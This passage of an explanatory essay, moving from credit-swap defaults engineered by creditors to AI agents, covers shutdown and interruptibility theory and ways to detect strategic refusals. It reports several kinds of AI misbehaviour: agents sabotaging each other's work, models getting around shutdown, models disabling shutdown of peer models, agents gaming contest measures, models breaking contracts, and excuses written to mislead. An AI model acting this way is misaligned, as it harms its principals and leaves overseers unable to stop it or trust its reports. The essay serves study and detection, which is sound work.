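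The other holders of the 8 percent notes would still get their interest, and the missed payment was too small to cause defaults on Hovnanian's other debts. Hovnanian's trigger cost was therefore close to zero. The sellers of protection stood to lose money. The hedge fund Solus had sold $260.5 million of protection by 28 December 2017, when Hovnanian announced the deal. If the new notes had fetched half their face value, Solus would have owed about $130 million.

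Solus had tried to outbid GSO by offering Hovnanian cheap financing, with a clause that would have put the company in default to Solus if it triggered the swaps. Hovnanian chose GSO's offer because the terms were better.

Hovnanian was not a party to any swap. GSO held the swaps, and it gave Hovnanian a cheap loan for agreeing to trigger them. A check of Hovnanian's own bets would therefore have found nothing. In the same way, an outsider with a bet on the dock could pay firm 1 to refuse both plans.

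Solus sued, but on 29 January 2018 the court declined to block the deal in advance because Solus had not shown that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. According to *CDS spat, CME's land grab and Mifid problems*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, GSO had made a similar deal in 2013, when it agreed to fund the Spanish gaming company Codere if Codere paid some interest two days late.

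*CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, summarizes how the two sides' experts disagreed about the effect of such deals on the market. Solus's expert argued that nobody can price protection if companies can arrange their own defaults, so sellers would leave. GSO's expert replied that sellers can charge more for the few companies likely to do this, and that the market had survived Codere. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, were closer to Solus's view. Their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) warned that deliberate defaults may be market manipulation, since the market relies on companies trying to avoid default. In 2019, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry body that writes the standard swap contracts, proposed a change to its definitions, as Bloomberg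 Law reported.

### Aurelius and Windstream

Hovnanian would have come out of its planned default with cheaper loans. The telecommunications company Windstream went bankrupt, and many observers believe that the hedge fund Aurelius wanted it to. Buccola, Mah and Zhang reject that belief in *The Myth of Creditor Sabotage* (2020), the source of most of the facts below.

In 2015 Windstream moved part of its network into a separate company and kept using it under a lease. It had promised some of its lenders not to sell assets and lease them back, so it had a new holding company sign the lease. For two years no lender objected. In 2017 Aurelius bought notes with a face value of $310 million. Buccola and colleagues estimate that it paid a little over $230 million for them. Aurelius then declared that Windstream had broken its promise.

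Under the terms of the notes, holders of 25 percent could demand immediate repayment after a breach, and holders of more than half could waive the breach. Aurelius held more than half, so it could demand repayment on its own and the other noteholders could not waive the breach without it. Windstream tried to dilute Aurelius's stake by issuing $560 million of new notes to lenders who agreed to the waiver. On 15 February 2019 a judge ruled that the lease had broken the promise and that the waiver was invalid, and awarded Aurelius $310 million plus interest. The judgment put Windstream in default on its other debts and threatened the credit line it used for daily expenses. Windstream filed for bankruptcy on 25 February. Its debt later settled at 29.5 cents on the dollar in the auction that set the swap payouts.

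Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of using swaps to profit from the collapse, but there is no public record of whether Aurelius held any. In *CDS Strikes Again (Aurelius and Windstream)*, on Credit Slips, the law professor Stephen Lubben criticized the ruling and mentioned the swaps as an allegation. A reader asked in the comments whether anyone knew if it was true. The case is good evidence that one creditor can bring down a company by enforcing a contract, but weak evidence of Aurelius's motive.

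### Who would pay to stop a saboteur

Buccola and colleagues argue that creditor sabotage hardly ever makes sense, because it destroys value and other people can profit by stopping it. In their example, a company owes $1,000 on its bonds and is worth $800 if it continues and $400 if it closes. An activist creditor holds $200 of the bonds and $1,000 of protection, and tries to block a rescue.

| | Acme continues | Acme closes | Change |
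|---|---|---|---|
| Activist | 160 | 680 | +520 |
| Other bondholders | 640 | 320 | −320 |
| Seller of protection | 0 | −600 | −600 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | −400 |

The swap only moves money from the seller to the activist, so closing Acme destroys $400 overall. Since the activist gains $520, the victims lose $920. They should be willing to spend up to that much to keep Acme open, and repaying the activist's bonds in full would cost them only $200. More destructive sabotage gives others more reason to prevent it, so a sensible investor would expect to be stopped and not try.

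The sums for Windstream look similar. Buccola and colleagues estimate that Aurelius would have made about $204 million if it had bought protection on three times the value of its notes. But Aurelius would have had to risk about $270 million in upfront fees, and in 2017 a rescuer could have expected to save Windstream for at most $78 million, the difference between the face value and market price of Aurelius's notes.

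They think Aurelius was more likely collecting a "breach tax", their term for buying notes at about 75 cents on the dollar and using the broken promise as leverage to demand full repayment or a settlement. As evidence, they cite a press release in which Aurelius said Windstream could have settled for less than it spent on the new notes and the lawsuit. A saboteur would not have wanted to settle. But Aurelius said this only after it had won, in reply to Windstream's public statement about the ruling, so the press release is weak evidence.

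The harder problem for their argument is that nobody rescued Windstream. Its lenders gave it only a brief respite. A group of financiers offered a refinancing, but the company doubted it could get the necessary consents in time. Buccola and colleagues attribute the collapse to mistakes that Aurelius could not have foreseen. They may be right, but even a market-implied loss of about $1.7 billion did not produce a rescue.

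They also acknowledge that rescuers may wait for one another. Suppose six sellers of protection would each lose $100 if Acme closed, and a rescue costs $200. Compared with letting Acme close, each seller gains about $67 if all six split the cost equally and $100 if the other five pay. The hidden positions Hu describes make this worse, because no seller knows how much the others stand to lose. Hu, writing two years earlier, thought that over-hedged creditors can have strong incentives to push companies into bankruptcy.

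Rescues do happen, though they may not last. In October 2014 a group of investors refinanced the electronics retailer RadioShack, but it filed for bankruptcy the following February. According to Hu, other creditors alleged that members of the group had sold protection against a RadioShack default and wanted only to delay one until that protection expired on 20 December. Standard General, the hedge fund that arranged the refinancing, dismissed this as a conspiracy theory.

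Buccola and colleagues exempt deals like Hovnanian's from their argument, because the company and its lenders benefit and have no reason to resist. Buccola discloses that he once represented Aurelius in litigation, although he has had no connection with it since 2012.

### Where the argument could fail among software agents

The case against sabotage depends on features of credit markets that many systems of software agents lack, most obviously time to respond. Buccola and colleagues stress that sabotage is slow enough for others to respond, and the Windstream lawsuit took about eighteen months to reach a judgment. In a system of software agents, however, a loading slot can close a second after a program refuses.

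A creditor also has to act openly, as Aurelius did when it bought a large stake and accused Windstream. But a program at the dock only has to decline a plan, which looks the same as an honest disagreement, so nobody may realize that there is a saboteur to stop.

A saboteur in the swap market also has to buy its bet. Protection on Windstream cost about 29 cents on the dollar up front, and a seller who suspected a plot could have charged more or refused to sell. An agent whose reward depends on its rank doesn't need to buy a bet against its rivals, because its reward already rises when they fall below it.

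Finally, outside money can replace a loan but not a program's consent. If every plan needs agent 1's agreement, the only way to save the slot is to pay firm 1. Suppose agent 1 maximizes firm 1's lead over firm 2. Each unit firm 2 hands over raises that lead by two, so firm 2 could save plan A by paying slightly more than 0.5. It would keep almost 3.5 instead of getting nothing. But the approved set contains no such payment, and allowing one would reward the threat. If firm 2's program also maximizes its own firm's lead, no payment can help, because anything that raises one firm's lead lowers the other's by the same amount.

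A designer who controls software agents can read their reward functions, whereas nobody could inspect Aurelius's books. This advantage is smaller when the agents belong to competing firms, and reading the reward functions would not reveal a bet that a firm had placed elsewhere.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides direct evidence of AI agents harming one another. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

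Every model tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four endings: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all accepted; and no settlement. For Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. For the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended in force or without a settlement. Some agents in other runs gave up and refused to escalate.

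The figure for Mythos 5 is based only on final outcomes, so it makes the model look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. Several Mythos 5 groups instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one contest, the agent that had been assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers gave up their tasks. Agents that have stopped fighting may still compete over the rule for settling the conflict.

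The agents sabotaged one another directly, rather than by making the system impose a fallback such as a stop or a refund. They were not rewarded for one another's losses and did harm because the others were in the way, so the experiment gives no evidence of how large a weight like *w* might be. It does show that agents can treat one another as enemies when nobody has told them to compete. All of the agents were Claude models, and groups that mix models from different companies might behave differently.

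Research on safety filters comes closer to using a protective mechanism as a weapon. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that an attacker can overload a filter shared by several agents and so deny service to the others. The attack works by delaying the filter's decisions, not by provoking refusals.

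## When the fallback is interruption or shutdown

For many AI systems, the fallback is that a person stops the agent, either temporarily, as when a driver takes over from a self-driving car, or permanently. Research on stopping AI agents has mostly focused on the risk that they will resist, because an agent that is switched off cannot finish its task. But an agent can also have a reason to get itself stopped, if stopping serves its goal better than continuing.

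### Why an agent might cause its own shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal score if they don't press the button and a separate score that rewards switching off if they do, so shutting down is its best move once they have pressed it. The problem arises before then, while the agent can still influence whether they press it.

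The table uses invented numbers. Normal work scores 10, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 percent by giving up 1 point of normal work.

| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent accepts a loss to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed when shutdown scores 4, and accepts a loss to get it pressed when shutdown scores 16. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their general model. The shutdown score is a fallback payoff, so an agent that causes its own shutdown because of that score is triggering the fallback strategically. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

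In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), it shows that under six assumptions an agent will reliably cause the shutdown button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards, and will otherwise reliably prevent the press. Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes would care once someone had asked it to stop, and the request would also be evidence that continuing is dangerous.

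Thorstad also drops the common requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. That would be an honest trigger, like a report of ice on the ramp that the agent would have made whatever its payoff from the fallback.

Experiments on language models have focused on resistance to shutdown. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that requesting the next maths problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time, although clearer instructions greatly reduced the rate in most cases. A test like this cannot identify a model that prefers to be stopped, because it would look the same as an obedient one.

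### Utility indifference

The middle row of the table suggests solving this by making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as normal work. A fixed score for shutdown would not keep the two equal, because the value of normal work changes. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose if someone presses the shutdown button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI might try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so he proposed making it indifferent instead. In Soares and colleagues' version of this idea, the agent's score after a first action *a* is

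- U_N, its normal score, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), its shutdown score plus a correction, if somebody does.

The correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where E[U_N | no press; a] is the normal score the agent expects after action *a* if nobody presses the button, and the other term is defined similarly. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown 4, the correction adds 6. If shutdown is worth 16, it subtracts 6. The agent expects 10 either way, so it will not pay anything to change the chance of a press. Cost-based redispatch applies the same principle to power plants, but here the payment exists only in the agent's score.

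Soares and colleagues found that this formula can leave the agent with no reason to keep its own creations stoppable. In their example, an agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes a little effort, which lowers the normal score. Machines that ignored the button would lower the shutdown score, but the correction would offset that loss. The agent therefore won't make even that small effort.

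The formula can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent's normal score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent does nothing, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal score *given no press* is 10. The correction raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent doubles its expected score without changing the coin's odds. An agent without access to the button could get the same result by committing itself to behave destructively on tails, so that someone else presses it.

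The dock programs could exploit a similar flaw. Say plans A and B are equally likely, and a designer scores each closed slot at agent 1's average payoff from the slots that open. If agent 1 accepts both plans, that average is 5. If it always refuses plan B, only plan A runs, so the average rises to 6 and the closed slots also score 6. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to refuse plan B, although the rule was meant to make it indifferent. Scoring each closed slot at what agent 1 would have received from that slot would avoid this. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning of this general kind might help, but they leave the details to future work.

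*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers five requirements for an agent: it should shut down on command, not prevent the command, not cause the command, build only stoppable subsystems, and otherwise do its job. The paper proves that no single reward can meet all five across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can rewrite its own reward.

In a newer approach, which Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one five-step run to another, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. It therefore has no reason to delay a shutdown, or to hurry one for a generous reward. In small simulated mazes where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game, the trained agents chose each length nearly equally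 often.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because the agent picks the short run just as often even when the long one would bring far more coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also notes a performance penalty and says the method falls short because it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Agents can also learn from experience to avoid or cause interruptions. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as one that, despite interruptions during training, eventually learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed why this definition doesn't extend easily to groups of agents.

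In one example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, since the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it would lose if Adam braked. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, but he doesn't dare use his brakes, which still work, because Bob's car is too close behind.

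El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious Adam, who brakes to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. In that case, a human would be strategically triggering the fallback to harm a rival.

Neither car has a best policy independent of what the other does, so the 2016 definition has nothing to aim at. *Dynamic safe interruptibility* concerns the learning process instead. Each agent keeps a table, *Q*, of the total reward it expects from each action in each state. The definition has two conditions:

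- interruptions must still let the agents try every action in every state again and again, without end;
- given the current state, action and tables, the next update to a table must not depend on θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Joint-action learners, which record what every agent did, satisfy the definition if they explore enough and their update rule does not use θ directly. An interruption changes what the agents do, but not what follows from a given joint action. If Bob's car records that it kept its distance and Adam's car braked, it learns the same thing whether Adam or the software applied the brakes.

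Interruptions can distort what independent learners learn, because these agents record only their own actions. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but picks at random on 20 percent of turns. Without interruptions, it plays 0 on 10 percent of turns. If interruptions override its choice on 90 percent of turns, it plays 0 on only 1 percent. The first agent then earns less from playing 0 and cannot detect that interruptions are the reason.

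The remedy is pruning. After each step, every agent receives a signal showing whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the step if one was. In the remaining steps, the second agent again plays 0 10 percent of the time, so the first agent learns what it would have learned without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that pruning restores the guarantee for independent learners. It should also stop an agent from learning that interruptions bring reward, as long as the reward arrives in a discarded step.

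Pruning works because, in their model, interruptions depend on the situation and the agents' actions, but not on what happens next. If a supervisor at the dock stopped the lorries only after seeing one skid, pruning would delete the skids from the data, and the programs would learn that an icy ramp is safe.

### Agents that know the rule

Dynamic safe interruptibility protects what agents learn from each step, but interruptions can still affect which situations agents encounter most often. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may push a group towards one equilibrium rather than another. Their proofs cover lookup tables, not the neural networks in modern systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Orseau and Armstrong's original result is also limited, since it holds only for certain algorithms and only in the limit of long training.

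A larger gap concerns agents that plan. Suppose a program's instructions mention that a human takes over after three failed rounds, and the program expects the human to favour its firm. It can work out that refusing three times will help its firm even if it has never experienced a takeover, so there are no interrupted rounds to prune from its learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize a related problem with agents that choose their actions by anticipating other agents' strategies. Interruptions affect these agents' choices again, and the definition of safe interruptibility would have to cover everything their policies depend on. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the original form of safe interruptibility requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. A language model that has read the shutdown rule does not meet that requirement.

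*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can either act or let a human choose for them. When each agent has a best action regardless of what the other does, both defer more often to a more rational human. But when the agents think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on the other's choice, they sometimes defer less often as the human becomes more rational.

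In another version, an agent defends a computer network and can ask a human who has already seen the attacker's move. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, the defender gains by asking whenever it is unsure about the relevant payoffs. A human decision can therefore be an attractive fallback even without compensation. Dable-Heath and colleagues point out that an agent that always asked would no longer be autonomous.

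### Another agent's button

Utility indifference was designed for one agent with one button. In a group, it leaves a gap:

1. The correction makes an agent's expected score the same whether or not somebody presses *its own* button. It has no term for anyone else's.
2. Before any press, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises its normal score and believes that nobody will press its button. Soares and colleagues prove this for a single agent.
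3. Stopping a competitor can raise the normal score, for example by freeing a lane or a loading slot.
4. The agent will therefore get a competitor stopped whenever the gain is worth more than the effort.

If this is right, each agent has to be indifferent to the interruption of any agent. This is an inference from Soares and colleagues' results, which concern only one agent's shutdown button.

Indifference to its own shutdown can make an agent more willing to attack another. Suppose robot 1 earns 4 when it shares a lane with robot 2, and 6 when only robot 2 is stopped. Robot 1 can crowd robot 2, which reduces its own earnings by 1 and causes a scare that makes a supervisor stop one of them, each with probability ½. If robot 1 earned nothing while stopped, it would expect ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 from crowding, which is less than 4, so it would leave robot 2 alone. Utility indifference removes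 this deterrent by correcting robot 1's utility when it is stopped to match what it earns when only robot 2 is stopped. Robot 1 then expects 5 from crowding whichever robot is stopped, so it crowds robot 2.

A designer could add corrections for robot 2's button, so that robot 1 expects the same score whichever robot the supervisor stops. This gets harder as the group grows, because the designer would have to estimate scores for every combination of running and stopped robots, of which there are four for two robots and 1,024 for ten. The building-site defect would probably occur here too, since a robot that is indifferent to whether robot 2 stops has no reason to keep robot 2's button working.

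There is some evidence that current models interfere with one another's shutdowns, though to prevent them rather than trigger them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested acted to protect another model, in some cases by disabling shutdown processes. A correction that covers only an agent's own shutdown button would not address this either.

### Agents that seek shutdown

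*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI a reason to trigger the fallback. The AI's only final goal would be to shut down, and its designers would make shutting down difficult. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access in exchange for useful work.

They claim three advantages. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. It also gives the AI less reason to keep gathering resources, whereas an AI that has made a thousand paperclips might keep making and counting more in case it had miscounted. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire, because if the safe opens only to someone who can break its codes, an AI that learns to hack will use the skill to switch itself off.

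The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues' point that an agent might do harm in order to be stopped. An AI that could not open the safe might threaten people until they opened it. The threat could be credible, because an agent that cares only about shutdown loses nothing by carrying it out. Goldstein and Robinson put the objection as a dilemma in which the AI will be dangerous if people resist it and useless if they keep giving in.

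They reply that misbehaviour shows that the designers set up the environment badly, and that the failure is safe because it ends in shutdown. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can change the terms and try again. One option is a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. This makes misbehaving a worse way for the AI to reach its goal than doing the work. They argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no environment can work.

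The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, because people can tolerate a few failures while they adjust the terms, but it is weaker for an AI that could do irreversible damage on its first attempt. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and giving deployed systems other goals, but those systems would then lack the tripwire.

Training an agent to seek shutdown could also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how such an agent might come to value the steps towards shutdown and stay on to keep taking them.

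In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI approaching a dangerous level of ability can escape it and press the button. Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers using this scheme would never build a dangerous AI. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that developers will test an AI that can escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one, that this AI will press the button at once, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that no engineer can guarantee that developers will stop. Conitzer shares this worry, since developers might keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work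 out of the AI.

If there are several such AIs, one might also try to shut down the others. Conitzer considers an AI that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world. If the AI helps similar AIs shut down, that is evidence that they will do the same for it. An AI that considered only what its actions cause would not have this reason to help. Conitzer suggests that defining the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs might be enough to prevent this. Goldstein and Robinson mention a more dangerous possibility, that an AI which regards all its copies as itself tries to destroy the world to make sure none of them is still running.

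## Telling strategic triggering from honest failure

Suppose the log at the loading dock shows that the slot closed because firm 1's program refused both plans. The program may have refused because firm 1 gained more from a closed slot, because its sensors detected ice, or because a message from firm 2 never arrived. The log entry is the same in all three cases. The program can also attach a reason to its refusal, but it can write "ice on the ramp" on a dry day without penalty.

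In a larger group, a saboteur can make honest agents cause the breakdown. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), language-model agents play a game in which they exchange messages and gain from cooperating only if all of them cooperate. An adversary that defected at random half the time gained an 11 percent payoff advantage by keeping the others unsure whether cooperation was still possible. Uncertain agents switched to safer choices, which prevented cooperation. An observer who blamed every agent that withdrew would accuse honest agents along with the adversary.

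### Changing only the fallback payoff

By definition, a strategic trigger depends on the fallback payoff. An experimenter can test for this by running the same task many times, varying only the fallback payoffs, and checking whether the trigger rate changes with them.

Suppose firm 1's program refuses in 30 percent of runs when the closed slot pays it 7, and in 12 percent when the slot pays 3. Ice and lost messages are equally common in both sets of runs, so they cannot explain the difference. If the two rates are r_H and r_L, the strategic share of the refusals at the high payoff is at least

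(r_H − r_L) / r_H,

which is 18/30, or 60 percent. The true share is higher if the program sometimes refuses only when the payoff is low, because those refusals hide an equal number of strategic ones.

This comparison doesn't identify which refusals were strategic, but a designer who can restart the program from a saved state can investigate a single refusal by replaying it, say, 20 times at each payoff. If the program refuses 19 times when the payoff is 7 and once when it is 3, the payoff almost certainly caused the refusal. If it refuses 19 times at both payoffs, something else caused the refusal.

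The experimenter should also vary firm 2's payoff while holding firm 1's fixed, because varying only firm 1's payoff could miss a program whose refusals are aimed at hurting firm 2. If a program closes the slot more often when this hurts firm 2 more, it may be aiming for that harm, or it may be trying to appear tough in later talks. Having the programs meet only once, with firm 1's program moving last, rules out the second explanation. The experimenter should also record which plan the programs choose when the slot opens, because a successful threat to refuse produces no refusals to count.

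### A protocol for AI agents

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) provides a useful template for the replays, although it concerns how agents' language affects a game of hidden roles. The researchers played 30 games, saved the state at the start of each in-game day, and replayed each day with one speaker's language changed. Because their model could give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they also ran unchanged replays to measure how much the results varied by chance. The changed and unchanged replays shared the same responses up to the first altered speech.

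At the dock, a similar experiment could work as follows.

1. Save the negotiation just before the programs learn what a closed slot pays, so that no earlier message depends on it.
2. Replay it with the closed slot paying firm 1 3, 5 or 7 and firm 2 always 2. Change only the number in the prompt.
3. Assign a dry, slightly icy or dangerous ramp at random at each payoff.
4. Run several unchanged replays of every case.
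5. Record refusals, hazard reports, silences and the plan chosen.

The ramp conditions show whether the program responds to the hazard as well as the money. The table gives invented closure rates for a program that responds to both.

| | Closed slot pays 3 | Closed slot pays 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ramp | 4% | 24% |
| Dangerous ramp | 70% | 95% |

On a dry ramp, at least five sixths of the closures at the high payoff are strategic. The bottom row is more worrying because the program leaves a dangerous ramp open 30 percent of the time when closing pays little, although the 95 percent shows it can usually recognise the danger. A test that used only the high payoff would make the program look careful.

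If the rates don't change with the payoff, the program may be honest or it may have overlooked the payoff. Asking it afterwards which outcome had the higher payoff can help show which. Yao and colleagues, who also reversed the best action by changing the payoffs, asked their agents comprehension questions after the main games, and the agents answered them all correctly. But a model can report the payoffs correctly without using them to choose. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) examined four open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, in 144 simple games. It tested whether a signal of the incentive inside each model predicted its choice, and whether altering that signal changed its preferences. The models differed in how this information reached their decisions, not in whether it was present. Researchers can also tell the program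 in some runs to choose the outcome with the highest payoff. If its refusals still don't follow the payoff, the test cannot detect strategic triggering in that program.

Wording can also affect the result. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raised models' cooperation rate by about 31 percentage points, with the payoffs unchanged. The estimate is reconstructed from published rates, not measured in new runs, but it is still a good reason not to call the closed slot "compensation" at one payoff and a "penalty" at another.

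A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. To test for this, experimenters can build scenarios from real logs and tell the model in half of the runs that it is being evaluated. If its refusals depend less on the payoff when it is told this, a reassuring result from any test the model might recognise is less trustworthy.

The experiment needs many runs. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the same maths questions while promising to reward either caution or confidence. At high reasoning effort, accuracy was 79 percent under the caution prompt and 67 percent under the confidence prompt, but each condition had 24 runs, so the difference was only three answers. About 200 runs at each payoff would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the trigger rate from 10 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent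 significance level.

### What experiments on AI agents have tested

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment designed to test whether AI agents leave an approved set to obtain a fallback they prefer. The search did not cover news or company reports, so such an experiment may exist. The buyers in Yao and colleagues' study who refused a fixed-price contract met the definition of strategic triggering, but they were avoiding a loss that any competent buyer would avoid. The study also varied the terms of the deal, but not what the buyers received for refusing it.

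The closest experiment on deliberate breakdown concerns broken contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models act as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. One part of the study tested whether models keep their promises by giving each model a ready-made contract and a programmed partner for 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their own payoff.

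Many models broke contracts even when their partner kept to them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 percent of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods. As suppliers, the three models tested broke between 16 and 42 percent of their contracts with a cooperative customer.

Sajja and colleagues then tested whether the contracts were simply too hard to fulfil by varying how often a compliant supplier could satisfy them, from 55 to 95 percent of the time. Breaches remained common throughout, so difficulty was not the main cause. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again, greatly reduced breaches.

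One Claude Opus 5 supplier came close to choosing a fallback. It delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped, judging that it would lose less by forgoing the payments than by continuing. But the experiment was not designed to test whether an agent's decision to breach depends on what it receives after the contract breaks down.

### Stated reasons as evidence

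The Opus supplier's motive is known because the supplier stated it in its reasoning. In an analysis they call preliminary, Sajja and colleagues classified breaches by the agents' reasoning, with help from a language model. They classified 93.6 percent of customers' breaches and 55.6 percent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

If an agent writes that it will break a contract to save money, that is good evidence that the breach was strategic, because the agent has little reason to invent this motive. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of an honest failure. The 44 percent of suppliers' breaches without one may have been mistakes, or the written reasoning may have left out the motive. Replaying those cases with different payoffs could show which.

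Incentives can also change the written record. In the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, promising to reward caution made the model's hidden reasoning about 550 characters longer but its visible answers shorter, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the increase in reasoning.

Stated reasons will probably become less reliable once money depends on them. In Yao and colleagues' games, agents never saw each other's reasons, and no payment depended on what they wrote. At a real dock, the stated reason for a refusal could determine who gets compensated, so training a program to earn more could train it to write convincing excuses. Penalising admissions could teach it to stop making them. The 2026 experiments did not compare earlier and later models, so they cannot show whether reliability has declined. For now, stated reasons are most useful for choosing which triggers to replay.

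### What Italian power plants expected

An outside investigator can look for times when the fallback became more or less attractive for reasons the agents did not control, since replaying the market is usually impossible. *Simplified Electricity Market Models with Significant Intermittent Renewable Capacity* (Graf, Quaglia and Wolak, 2020) did this for inc-dec gaming in Italy, using hourly offers from 61 gas-fired generating units in 2017 and 2018. In Italy, redispatch pays each unit the price it asked for, and a unit that has to produce less buys back its power at the price it offered.

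They first estimated the chance that the grid operator would raise or lower each unit's output after the day-ahead market. Their model used factors such as forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and power line limits. It correctly classified 94 percent of hours for increases and 89 percent for decreases, but identified only about half of the actual adjustments.

They then compared each unit's day-ahead markup (its offer price minus its estimated production cost) with the predicted chance of redispatch. They controlled for lasting differences between units and, in most versions, for the hour and month.

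| Rise of 10 percentage points in the chance that the operator will | Main estimates of the change in markup, per MWh | Most cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| raise the unit's output | up €8–10 | up €5 |
| lower the unit's output | down €15–16 | down €6 |

Inc-dec gaming would produce both changes. For one night in April 2018, a unit offered much of its output at zero and then offered to buy power back at €0.01 per MWh.

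Graf and colleagues found that among units that one of the two markets had called on, the average markup was about zero when the predicted chance of redispatch was zero. This is the field equivalent of the runs with a low fallback payoff, because it shows how the plants bid when they had no prospect of redispatch.

The evidence has limits. On days with little demand for gas power, a unit might ask a high price because a few hours of sales would not cover the cost of starting up, whereas redispatch payments would. The estimates kept the same direction when the sample was limited to units that one of the markets had called on, which addresses part of this concern. But a plant avoiding a start-up loss is also responding to the better terms of redispatch, so the method detects strategic behaviour without showing that it was abusive. The estimates are also averages, so they cannot establish that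 any particular plant behaved strategically. Quaglia also works for Terna, the company that operates the Italian grid.

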